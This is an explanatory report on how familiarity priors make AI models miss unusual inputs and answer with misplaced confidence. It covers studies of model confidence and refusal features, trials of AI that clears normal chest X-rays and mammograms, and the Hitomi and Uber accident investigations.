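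The models overlooked missing parts more often than added ones. They gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of pictures with a part removed, and for 22% to 36% of pictures with a part added. One possible reason is that an added part puts something new in the picture, while a missing part leaves only background. Overlooking missing parts would be a problem for inspection systems, since many faults are of this kind, such as a missing bolt.

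There is some evidence that the models' internal signals contained the right count. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of image encoders, the parts that process the picture, and it was right about the legs 95% of the time. In two of the models that Alzahrani and colleagues examined, attention to the counted parts was higher when the answer was right, by 35% in one and 20% in the other. Attention is the weight that the network gives to each part of the picture when it produces the answer. The radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla without noticing it are a loose parallel.

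But strengthening the models' attention to those parts recovered only a few of the lost answers. Alzahrani and colleagues compared this with three other remedies, and the table gives the average change in percentage points on altered pictures:

| Remedy | Models tested | Right answers | Answers giving the usual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the parts to be counted | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
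| Warning that some pictures are altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Switching on reasoning | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Strengthening attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

The last row is an upper estimate, because the researchers tried 12 settings and kept the best one for each model. The warning told the models to count only what they actually saw. Radiologists who received a list of possible findings almost stopped missing the breast mass, but these models were still wrong nearly half the time after a direct warning about altered pictures.

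The row for reasoning compares the same models with reasoning on and off. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning, to about 40% on some of the questions, and then fell. They attribute the fall to overthinking, but models may also reason for longer about pictures that are harder for them. On 36% of the questions, o3 did no reasoning, perhaps because the pictures looked easy.

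Neither collection contains real medical scans, so the results do not show how often a model would overlook an abnormality such as a missing kidney. Developers of medical software also train it on the kind of image it will read, and they may set it to check for specific abnormalities. But the altered pictures do show that a model can be highly accurate on ordinary examples and very inaccurate on unusual ones.

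### Whether confidence falls when familiarity misleads

These tests count errors but do not show how often the models had low confidence when they made them. Low confidence could still have served as a warning. Fascendini and colleagues did not measure confidence. Vo and colleagues call the models overconfident, partly because o4-mini used its tools for cropping and enlarging pictures on only 30% of questions, which is indirect evidence.

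Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, measured the confidence of a model's wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. They first selected general-knowledge questions that the model repeatedly answered correctly. They then put a short introduction before each question, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and collected the questions that the model now got wrong.

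They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the first piece of the answer, the gap in probability between the two most likely first pieces, and semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from an equal number of wrong ones. Depending on the model and the measure, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers had confidence above the threshold.

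Confidence therefore fell in most cases, and a warning based on it would have caught 60% to 90% of these errors, but it would also have flagged many right answers. The same questions tended to produce the errors above the threshold under different introductions, so these errors were not random noise. For one Llama model, the sets of confident errors under two introductions overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for randomly chosen sets of errors.

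Training a model to follow instructions appears to raise the confidence of its errors. For the basic version of Mistral, a model with seven billion parameters, about 20% of the errors had a confidence of at least 50%. For the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a confidence of at least 90%. This suggests that the designers' later training removed some warnings. However, the researchers selected questions separately for each version, so the two sets of errors differ.

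In a follow-up paper, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) reported a similar range, 9% to 43%, for errors that models made confidently despite knowing the answer. Existing methods for reducing false answers did disproportionately badly on these errors, even when their average results looked good. A probe trained specifically on such errors outperformed the general methods by only 1% to 5%.

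This evidence bears only indirectly on altered riddles, because the errors came from rewording questions without changing what they asked. A model might be more confident in a riddle's stored answer than in a wrong answer to an ordinary question, or the changed word might lower its confidence.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. On well-known facts, the model was right 62% of the time, and the average probability it assigned to the words in its responses was about 0.89. On obscure facts from before the end of its training data, it was right only 33% of the time, but the average probability was still about 0.86. The average probability for its five most confident wrong answers was about 0.95, and four of those answers concerned obscure facts that were probably in its training data.

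Confidence fell much less than accuracy, and the confidence scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. This may be partly because the measure averages over a whole sentence, which includes many routine words that are easy to predict whether or not the fact is right.

### How a familiar name suppresses a refusal

A language model can also warn its user by declining to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the internal signals that control when Google's Gemma 2 models do this. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which represents a model's internal state as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. Researchers can then check when each feature is active.

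"Do I Know This Entity?" tested which basketball players, films, cities and songs a language model could give facts about. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some of the model's internal features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. A feature for unknown names responded to the invented player "Wilson Brown" and to the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

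The last three are altered versions of famous names, so the model does sometimes notice a small change. These are chosen examples and don't show how often this happens, but they suggest that the outcome depends on what the model has learned to recognise. A wrong number in a film title changes the name itself, while a riddle with one changed word keeps most of its familiar text.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect the model's answers by *steering*, which means adding a feature to the model's internal state as though it were strongly active. Gemma 2 2B normally declined some of their 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the feature for unknown names made it decline nearly all of them, as well as a separate question about a famous player. Blocking that feature greatly reduced refusals. Adding the feature for known names reduced refusals only slightly, but in one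 example it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown.

The comparison with adding randomly chosen features makes it unlikely that just any large disturbance would have the same effect. But the steering was strong, about twice the size of the internal state itself, and the effects were weaker in larger models. The experiment shows that the features can control refusals, but it doesn't measure how much they do so in ordinary use.

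Ferrando and colleagues also found that when the model processes a known name, some parts of the network attend more to it and carry facts about it towards the answer. Adding the feature for unknown names reduced this attention, even for known names. The same signal therefore affects both whether the model answers and whether it retrieves stored facts.

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a group of connected features that is active by default and leads the model to say it lacks the information to answer. If the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names suppress this default, so the model answers. If it is about the unknown "Michael Batkin", the default stays active and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer,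 the model consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

This can also happen without any intervention. If the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the name may still suppress the refusal, because the model treats familiarity as a sign that it has the facts. The user then gets a plausible made-up answer with no warning. A rule that sends questions to a human only when the model declines to answer would miss these cases.

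Anthropic's experiments show how a confident miss could arise, but Anthropic does not report how common such misses are. A partly familiar name is a good candidate for causing one. The method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and took a few hours of human work per prompt.

Some warning may remain elsewhere in the model. Ferrando and colleagues studied questions that an earlier Gemma model had answered instead of declining, and found another feature that was more active before wrong answers. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, which is well above chance but far from reliable.

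### A small model that answers by default

Kazei's study disagrees with this account for at least one model. In Qwen3-1.7B, answering appears to be the default, and declining needs a special signal. The questions fell into three groups:

| Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known older facts | 89 | 54 | 0 |
| Obscure older facts | 51 | 102 | 0 |
| Facts from after the training data ended | 95 | 246 | 147 |

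On questions about older facts, the model gave 156 wrong answers and never declined to answer. Nearly every question in the last group named a year, and the refusals almost always began by mentioning the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. The model seems to have declined because a question looked recent, not because it lacked the answer. In effect, it treated any question without a recent date as easy, however obscure the fact.

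Kazei also searched for features that were active when the model was about to make something up, and found a clear signal for refusals but none for invented answers. This suggests that the model invents an answer simply when its ordinary way of answering has no fact to supply. Failing to find a signal is weak evidence that none exists, because the search used one set of features that captured only about half of the variation in the model's internal state.

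Steering had a more limited effect in Qwen than in Gemma. Kazei took 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly and pushed its internal state towards refusal just before it began to write. With the strongest push, all 30 responses began with the wording of a refusal, but only 30% ended as refusals, and in the rest the model went on to answer. Making the model start with the same words, without steering its internal state, worked about as well. Pushing in the other direction turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, so the model had mostly been right to decline.

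The disagreement may reflect real differences between models. Llama 3.2 3B declined 475 of the 487 recent questions it did not get right, which fits the idea that declining is its default. Gemma 2 2B was between Llama and Qwen. Kazei suggests that the default depends on the training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Kazei also notes that Llama's developers describe a stage in which they taught the model to decline questions it had confidently answered wrongly.

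Kazei found no similar stage in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. But according to Google's report on Gemma 2, quoted by Ferrando and colleagues, Google used examples that encourage refusals, so Llama and Gemma may differ less than they seem to. Kazei also warns that nobody checked all the reference answers to the questions before the experiments, and an automated check of the recent questions flagged 22 as having a wrong answer or a false premise.

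### How much of this is a designer prior

These models learned from data which names are familiar and how many legs a puma usually has, so designers did not supply those expectations directly. The clearest evidence that designers did add something comes from Gemma. Ferrando and colleagues found features for known and unknown names in the base model, which had only learned to continue text. The same features controlled refusals in the chat model, which Google had trained further to answer users. The researchers infer that this later training put the existing features to a new use.

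The link between familiarity and answering is therefore closer to an assumption built in by designers than the familiarity itself is. When developers reward a model for answering questions about well-known people and declining questions about unknown ones, they assume that a model that recognises a name also has the facts. This is usually true, and without some such rule the model would decline far too often or invent facts about everyone. Rewards that favour guessing may push the model further towards answering.

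Developers can change the default, but a stricter one can also reduce the number of right answers. Llama got at most one of the 488 recent questions right, while Qwen got 95 right and 246 wrong. Some of this difference may come from what each model had learned, since their training data may have ended at different times. A stricter default also does not help when a name is familiar enough to override it.

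An alarm could instead use signals about the particular answer. Kazei trained probes to predict from a model's internal state whether it would correctly answer questions from a collection called PopQA. For Llama, the probe was about 25 percentage points more accurate than predictions based on the question's text alone. Llama's probes also worked fairly well on other collections of questions without retraining. The improvement was 4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 6 for a larger Qwen model, so size made little difference between those two. The gap between Llama and Qwen could come from the developers' training methods or from anything else that differs between the models.

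There is less reason to attribute the errors on altered riddles and pictures to a designer prior, because the researchers tested finished models and did not trace the errors to any choice made in training. A direct test would train two copies of one base model, varying only how strongly training rewards answering familiar questions, and compare their errors and confidence on the altered versions.

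## Hospital trials: scans given less human reading

Hospitals have begun to test programs whose confidence determines how much human attention a scan gets. Unlike tests with riddles and altered photographs, these trials use scans from real patients, so they can show how often this approach misses something that matters to a patient.

Most of the programs measure normality indirectly, by scoring each abnormality on a list and counting a film as normal if the highest score is low. Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues used such a rule in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, with a commercial program, Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, that scores ten abnormalities from 0 to 100. They subtracted the highest score from 100 and used the result as the film's normality score.

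Set to a cautious threshold, the program cleared 314 of 1,670 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. Radiologists had classed the findings on four of these as urgent. One was a harmless lymph node, but another was a mass at the root of the left lung, which a CT scan confirmed. The program checks for widening only in the upper part of the space between the lungs, and the researchers suspect that this is why it missed the mass. If so, the mass was missed for much the same reason as the Paget's disease on the pelvis X-ray.

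A hospital can use the label "normal" to move an X-ray down the queue, so that a radiologist reads it later, possibly much later. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. In breast screening, where two radiologists usually read each scan, a hospital can use the label to drop one of the two readings. The program can also issue the normal report itself, in which case a radiologist may never see the X-ray. Nash and colleagues propose that the patient's doctor could still ask for a radiologist's review.

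### Thirty-one misses at five NHS sites

Storey and colleagues ran a silent trial of a commercial program, Annalise CXR Enterprise, at five NHS sites for 12 months. The program processed new films, but its output did not affect anyone's care. The program labelled 12,422 of 63,083 adult chest X-rays normal. The researchers compared its labels with the radiologists' reports, and experts reviewed the disagreements. They identified 31 clinically significant misses, mostly subtle or overlapping lesions.

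Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05%, which is 31 of the 63,083 films in the department's whole workload. But the program had called 50,661 of those films abnormal, so they could not be misses of this kind. Among the rest, which would have moved down the queue, the rate was about 0.25%, or 1 in 400. This is the rate that matters to a patient whose film the program has just called normal. A designer could also halve the 0.05% figure without making the program better at recognising disease, by having it clear half as many films at the same error rate.

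Even 0.25% is probably too low. The experts reviewed only disagreements, so they did not check the roughly 11,700 films that both the program and the radiologist called normal. If both had missed the same abnormality, the film counted as a correct "normal". The true number of misses is about 34 if radiologists overlook one in ten of the significant abnormalities that the program misses, and 62 if they overlook half. The errors probably overlap, since subtle lesions are hard for people to see too. Schalekamp and colleagues criticise an earlier study for the same design.

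The software that sorted the written reports into normal and abnormal is another source of error. When the researchers counted the misses, they excluded 412 normal reports that it had labelled abnormal. Any abnormal report labelled normal would have made a miss look like agreement, and the review of disagreements would not have found the error.

### How cautious the program has to be

Having specialists re-read every film avoids much of this problem. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024) did this for films from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*. Two chest radiologists, who did not see the program's output, labelled 1,231 films "remarkable" and 730 "unremarkable". Films labelled "unremarkable" could still show minor findings.

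The researchers then tried several thresholds. Sensitivity is the share of remarkable films that the program flags, and specificity is the share of unremarkable films that it clears. The numbers of films below follow from the published percentages:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Unremarkable films cleared | Remarkable films cleared by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 179 | about 1 |
| 98% | 52.7% | 385 | about 25 |

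The looser setting would spare radiologists from reading about 230 more films, but roughly one in ten of those would show something remarkable. One such film showed a tumour that looked like a pleural plaque, a usually harmless thickening of the lining around the lung. The radiologist who originally reported it had sent the patient for a CT scan. The program missed the tumour when its alarm threshold was set for 98% sensitivity, but flagged it at 99% and 99.9%. This is close to the case at issue here, a dangerous finding that resembles a harmless one.

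A more cautious threshold did not always help. The program missed a faint fresh rib fracture in a 49-year-old woman at every setting. The hospital's report missed it too, so the film would have counted as agreement in the NHS trial.

The hospitals' own reports missed 158 of the remarkable films, a sensitivity of 87.2%. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), the program made fewer critical misses than the reports when its sensitivity was at least 98%. But when the researchers lowered its sensitivity to 87.2%, so that it also missed 158 films, a larger share of its misses were critical than of the reports' misses. A finding was critical if it would make a radiologist phone the referring doctor at once, check that somebody had acted on it, or explicitly call for follow-up scans. The radiologist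 who graded the misses did not know whether the program or the report had made them.

Plesner suggests that radiologists interpret a film in light of the patient's situation, information the program does not have. Radiologists may therefore be more likely to miss a trivial finding than a serious one, so a program with the same sensitivity may be less safe. Plesner concludes that a program must be more sensitive than a radiologist before it can report films alone. Since the study proposes settings that meet this requirement, its results are mostly reassuring about the program as a hospital would use it.

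### A program that outperformed the reports

An earlier Danish study offers some of the strongest numbers against the worry that such programs hide disease. It tested ChestLink, which the company Oxipit designed to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* gives these results for 1,529 patients at four hospitals:

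| | ChestLink | Radiology reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal films flagged (of 1,100) | 99.1% | 72.3% |
| Critical films flagged (of 617) | 99.8% | 93.5% |
| Normal films cleared (of 429) | 28.0% | 91.8% |

ChestLink missed one critical film, which showed a subtle sign of pneumonia, while the reports missed about 40. But it also flagged 309 of the 429 normal films, and a program that flagged every film would miss nothing. The researchers said comparing ChestLink's accuracy with that of radiologists was not meaningful, because radiologists also have to avoid false alarms. Nearly two thirds of the abnormalities missing from the reports were minor findings that these hospitals do not routinely mention.

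The study was also retrospective, so no hospital acted on ChestLink's output. It shows that designers can make a program cautious enough to miss very little disease. However, the program would save only a little human reading, since ChestLink correctly cleared only 7.8% of all the films.

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of programs that sort chest X-rays. They conclude that such programs are ready for clinical use, although only two of the studies were prospective and they rated five, including the ChestLink study, as having a high risk of bias. Their figures also show how much the miss rate depends on the patients:

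| Patients | Films that were abnormal | Abnormal films called normal | Films called normal that were abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several sites in India | 0.3% | 33% | 0.10% |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 3.8% | 0.08% |
| Hospital patients, Singapore | 61% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| Hospital patients, Denmark (ChestLink) | 72% | 0.9% | 7.7% |

The program in India missed a third of the abnormal films, yet only 1 in 1,000 of the films it cleared was abnormal. Clearing every film unread would have given a rate of 3 in 1,000. ChestLink missed fewer than 1 in 100 abnormal films, but almost 8% of the films it cleared were abnormal, because most of its patients were ill. A low rate of abnormal films among those cleared may therefore reflect the patients' health more than the program's accuracy. The studies also define "abnormal" differently.

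### Randomised evidence from breast screening

Breast screening provides better evidence, because a missed cancer is usually discovered later even if nobody looks at the scan again. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

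The first row of the table comes from a review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and the other rows come from the trial's final report by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

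| | With the program | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The program also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. If sending low-risk scans to a single reader had hidden many cancers, interval cancers should have risen, but there were 82 with the program and 93 without it.

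ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes this as a 12% reduction, but the difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly succeeded.

The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. The group with the program had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would probably not have been found during the follow-up, so detecting them raises the sensitivity without showing that fewer cancers were missed. Interval cancers are a more direct measure of missed cancers. The group with the program also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, 43 compared with 59, although the trial reported this only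 as a description.

MASAI removed the second reader for low-risk scans and also showed the remaining reader the program's marks. A second reader might have found cancers in some of those scans, but the marks may have made up for that loss by helping the remaining reader, even if some readers relied on them too much. At least one radiologist still read every scan, and Gommers says the results do not support replacing radiologists. The trial also used only one program and one type of mammography machine, in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists.

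A Spanish study went further and counted low-risk scans as normal without anyone reading them. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the study included 31,301 women. The program classed about two thirds of the scans as low risk, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Compared with ordinary double reading, cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and the share of women called back for more tests rose from 4.8% to 5.5%.

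This is encouraging, but the total could rise even if cancers were missed among the unread scans, provided the program helped radiologists find more than enough extra cancers among the others to make up for them. Counting interval cancers, as MASAI did, would help to show whether this happened. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, a program on its own found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.04. Together, these studies make it unlikely that such programs miss a large share of ordinary breast cancers.

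### Rare and new diseases

All the breast trials concern a disease that the designers built the program to find. The developers of the MASAI program used more than 200,000 examinations to train and test it. The trials therefore provide little evidence about abnormalities that were missing from the training data or from the list of findings the program was built to detect.

Trials of chest X-rays cover more diseases, but each rare one appears only a few times. If a disease shows up on 1 film in 20,000, the NHS trial would include about three cases, and the Danish study of 1,961 patients would probably include none. If the program called all three NHS cases normal, that trial's misses would rise from 31 to 34 and its miss rate among cleared films from 0.25% to 0.27%, a change too small to notice. If the program flagged all three, its true miss rate for that disease could still be as high as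 63%, at the usual 95% confidence.

Testing these programs on a new disease is even harder. The Danish films date from 1 to 12 January 2020, several weeks before doctors diagnosed Denmark's first case of COVID-19. One study in the review by Vasilev and colleagues tested a program on COVID-19 and tuberculosis, which the program's training had not included. The review's average sensitivity of 97.8% excludes those tests because each covered only one disease.

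Newer programs that write full reports are not limited to a fixed list of findings. But in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, the Stanford radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong says they still struggle with certain rare and subtle findings and fill the gaps with invented statements.

### Re-reading a random sample

Storey and colleagues could count 31 misses because a radiologist had reported every film. If the program had issued the normal reports itself, there would have been no radiologist's reports to compare them with. A miss would be discovered only if the patient became ill and somebody rechecked the old film. Nash and colleagues point out that hospitals would lose their usual audits of disagreements between readers, and that relying on staff to report incidents is unlikely to be enough, since they rarely report problems with medical devices. The program could also get worse without anyone noticing,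 for example after a hospital buys a new X-ray machine.

They suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the films the program has called normal. The selection has to be random because if radiologists checked only the films the program was least sure about, they would never see the abnormal films it had confidently called normal.

The number of films needed follows from a short calculation. If the program misses something on a fraction r of the films it clears, the chance that n randomly chosen films contain no miss is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 0.05%, this chance falls to 5% when

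n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9995 ≈ 5,990

After about 6,000 re-reads without a miss, a hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.05%. Finding even one miss makes the task much larger:

| Misses found | Re-reads needed to show a rate below 0.05% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 6,000 |
| 1 | about 9,500 |
| 2 | about 12,600 |

This 0.05% is a share of the films called normal, so it is a much stricter standard than the NHS trial's 0.05% of all films. At that trial's rate of 0.25%, 6,000 re-reads would turn up about 15 misses. A good program can also fail, because even if its true rate were 0.01%, a fifth of the limit, the first 6,000 films would still contain at least one miss about 45% of the time.

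An audit of six thousand films would also use up almost half of the first year's saving, since the five NHS sites together produced 12,422 "normal" films in a year. An average site would need more than two years to collect enough films, even if its radiologists re-read every one. Hospitals could share the work, and the Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) calls for a single national system to monitor such programs. But if 100 hospitals each re-read 60 films, a fault at one of them could easily go unnoticed.

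The calculation assumes that the radiologists re-reading the films miss nothing. But perhaps 1 film in 400 would show anything important, and people miss more when targets are rare. If the radiologists overlooked 30% of the abnormalities, as breast radiologists did during routine screening in the experiment by Evans and colleagues, the hospital would need about 8,600 clean re-reads instead of 6,000. Mixing in films with known abnormalities would make targets less rare and show how many the readers miss.

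Re-reading may also help the radiologists. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only suspicious films could lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that trainees would get too little practice with normal films. They suggest giving both groups some films the program has cleared.

A random sample is still unlikely to reveal that the program misses a rare disease. If the disease appears on 1 in 20,000 of the cleared films, there is a 74% chance that 6,000 re-reads will include no cases. For serious diseases, a hospital could instead check later diagnoses among all the patients whose films the program cleared, much as MASAI counted interval cancers, but this may take years.

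### What the law allows

UK law does not currently let a program report an X-ray on its own. The rules on medical radiation, known as IR(ME)R, require a clinical evaluation of each exposure, and *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* define this as interpreting the resulting information, "including the outcome and implications". The NHS's official guidance for England, *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations*, states that only trained human operators can be responsible for this evaluation. The implications matter because, in an example from Nash and colleagues, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is clear.

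These rules appear to allow moving a film down the queue, because a person still evaluates it. *UKIO 2025 Reflections* (2025), from ChestLink's maker Oxipit, describes another possible route, in which a radiologist signs off the automatic report and the hospital has robust quality checks. That would keep a person legally responsible, but it would provide little protection if the radiologist signed without looking carefully at the film.

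The rules may change. In September 2026 a national commission recommended that new medical AI models start under close supervision, like learner drivers, and gain fuller authorisation as they prove safe. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) adds that the commission wants continuous monitoring for as long as a device is in use. These are only recommendations, and the government has promised a formal response.

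The European Union has already allowed companies to sell programs for this purpose. ChestLink has a CE mark, the certificate that a medical device needs for sale there, for reporting chest X-rays with no abnormality. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, writes that Vara was certified in September 2026 to report normal breast screening scans automatically in 32 European countries, without direct review by a radiologist. A CE mark covers the product, but a hospital must also follow its country's rules on who may report a scan.

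## Accident and failure investigations: real readings treated as errors

Instruments sometimes give false readings, so engineers often program a machine to ignore any reading that is too far from what they expect. If their expectation is wrong, the machine can also ignore a true reading. Investigators can trace such a failure step by step if the machine recorded its sensor readings and what its software did next.

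### The gate in a tracking filter

Programs that track an aircraft or a satellite often use a *Kalman filter*. The filter predicts the next measurement, compares the prediction with the actual measurement and moves its estimate part of the way towards it. How far it moves depends on the filter's own uncertainty, a standard deviation σ₁, and on the sensor's typical error, σ₂. A false measurement could drag the estimate a long way off, so designers usually add a *gate*. The filter then uses a measurement only if

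|measurement − prediction| ≤ k × √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

A common choice for k is 3. If the errors follow a normal distribution and both uncertainties are accurate, this gate rejects only about 1 good measurement in 370.

Suppose a filter predicts that a satellite is pointing at 0° when it is really pointing at 1.4°. A sensor with a typical error of 0.1° correctly measures 1.4°. What happens next depends on how confident the filter is:

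| Filter's uncertainty | Largest difference accepted | Reading of 1.4° | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 3.0° | Accepted | 1.39° |
| 0.1° | 0.42° | Rejected | 0° |

For the overconfident filter, the correct reading is almost ten standard deviations from the prediction. The pump monitor described earlier moved its estimate halfway towards a surprising reading, but a gate gives such a reading no weight.

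A filter's uncertainty normally grows while it has no usable measurements, so the gate widens and may eventually accept the true reading. But a wrong estimate can also drift further from the truth. If the error grows by 0.36° a minute, a gate with k = 3 will accept the true reading again only if the filter's uncertainty grows by more than about 0.12° a minute.

An accurate filter would reject five independent good readings in a row only about once in 7 trillion attempts, so a long run of rejections means that either the sensor has broken or the filter's estimate is wrong. The filter can't determine which without a third source of information, but it could at least raise an alarm.

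### The loss of Hitomi

Japan's space agency, JAXA, launched the X-ray telescope Hitomi in February 2016 and lost it on 26 March. Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* puts its cost at $273 million. The sequence of events comes from JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), which combines satellite data with simulations.

Hitomi's gyroscopes measured how fast it was turning, and a star tracker used the positions of stars to work out which way it was pointing. Gyroscopes have a small, steady error that adds up over time, so a Kalman filter used the star tracker to estimate this error and subtract it. After each turn towards a new target, the software restarted the filter with settings that made it react strongly to new measurements. This saved observing time but briefly made the estimated gyroscope error far too large. On earlier occasions, further star tracker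 readings had soon corrected the estimate.

On 26 March the star tracker dropped out just after the restart, probably because it had too few bright stars. The estimated gyroscope error stayed at 21.7° an hour, when the real error was only about 0.3°. Hitomi was not turning, but the software calculated that it was and used the reaction wheels to stop the supposed rotation, which made the satellite start rotating.

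The star tracker resumed about four minutes later and measured the true direction, but the designers had programmed the software to ignore its readings whenever they differed from the estimate by more than 1°. A difference growing at 21.7° an hour passes 1° after 2.8 minutes and reaches about 1.4° after four. On these figures, the software would have accepted the readings if the star tracker had resumed a little over a minute sooner.

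The designers set this limit because the star tracker sometimes produced stray readings, the gyroscopes were fairly accurate on their own, and ground staff could step in if necessary. But the limit was fixed, so it didn't account for how unreliable the estimate was just after a restart. A limit based on the filter's own uncertainty might have accepted the star tracker's readings, since that uncertainty is normally very high just after a restart.

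Hitomi also had a sun sensor, which could have shown that the solar panels were turning away from the sun. The designers decided not to use it for this because its accurate range was 20°, while normal observations allowed a range of 30°. They worried that it would interrupt observations by triggering safe mode unnecessarily. Instead, the software calculated the sun's direction from its own estimate of the satellite's orientation, so the alarm depended on the estimate it was supposed to check.

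The star tracker could supply four readings a second. Noise might spoil a few of them, but it would hardly explain minutes of readings that all disagreed with the estimate. JAXA had considered an automatic alarm for when the filter stopped using the star tracker's readings, but it left the monitoring to ground staff and did not explain the procedure to them properly. Less than two hours after the trouble began, a ground station received data that included the wrong gyroscope figure and a drop in power.

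The Hitomi satellite would probably have survived the rejected readings if its thruster settings had been correct. After about six hours of slow rotation, the reaction wheels reached their limit and the software switched to thrusters, which should have turned Hitomi back towards the sun. But an operator had entered negative numbers in the thruster settings where the program needed positive ones, and nobody had checked the result in a simulator. The thrusters made Hitomi spin faster until its solar panels broke off.

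### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what the software did in that time.

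The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from its past positions and from what objects with that label usually do. Uber had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. The software treated "other" objects as stationary, and whenever an object's label changed, it stopped using the object's past positions.

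| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
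| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman's steady movement across the road was the clearest sign of danger, but the software lost track of that movement each time it changed her label. The changing labels also indicated that the software could not identify what it was tracking. A more cautious design could have slowed the car for that reason alone.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but no sound or message alerted the operator when it began. After the delay, the software planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber allowed hard braking only if it could prevent a collision entirely. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

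The delay probably mattered less than the lost positions. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. Even if the brakes had taken effect instantly, the car would have needed about 21 metres to stop at full braking power. Uber also limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed only to roughly 30 to 35 mph.

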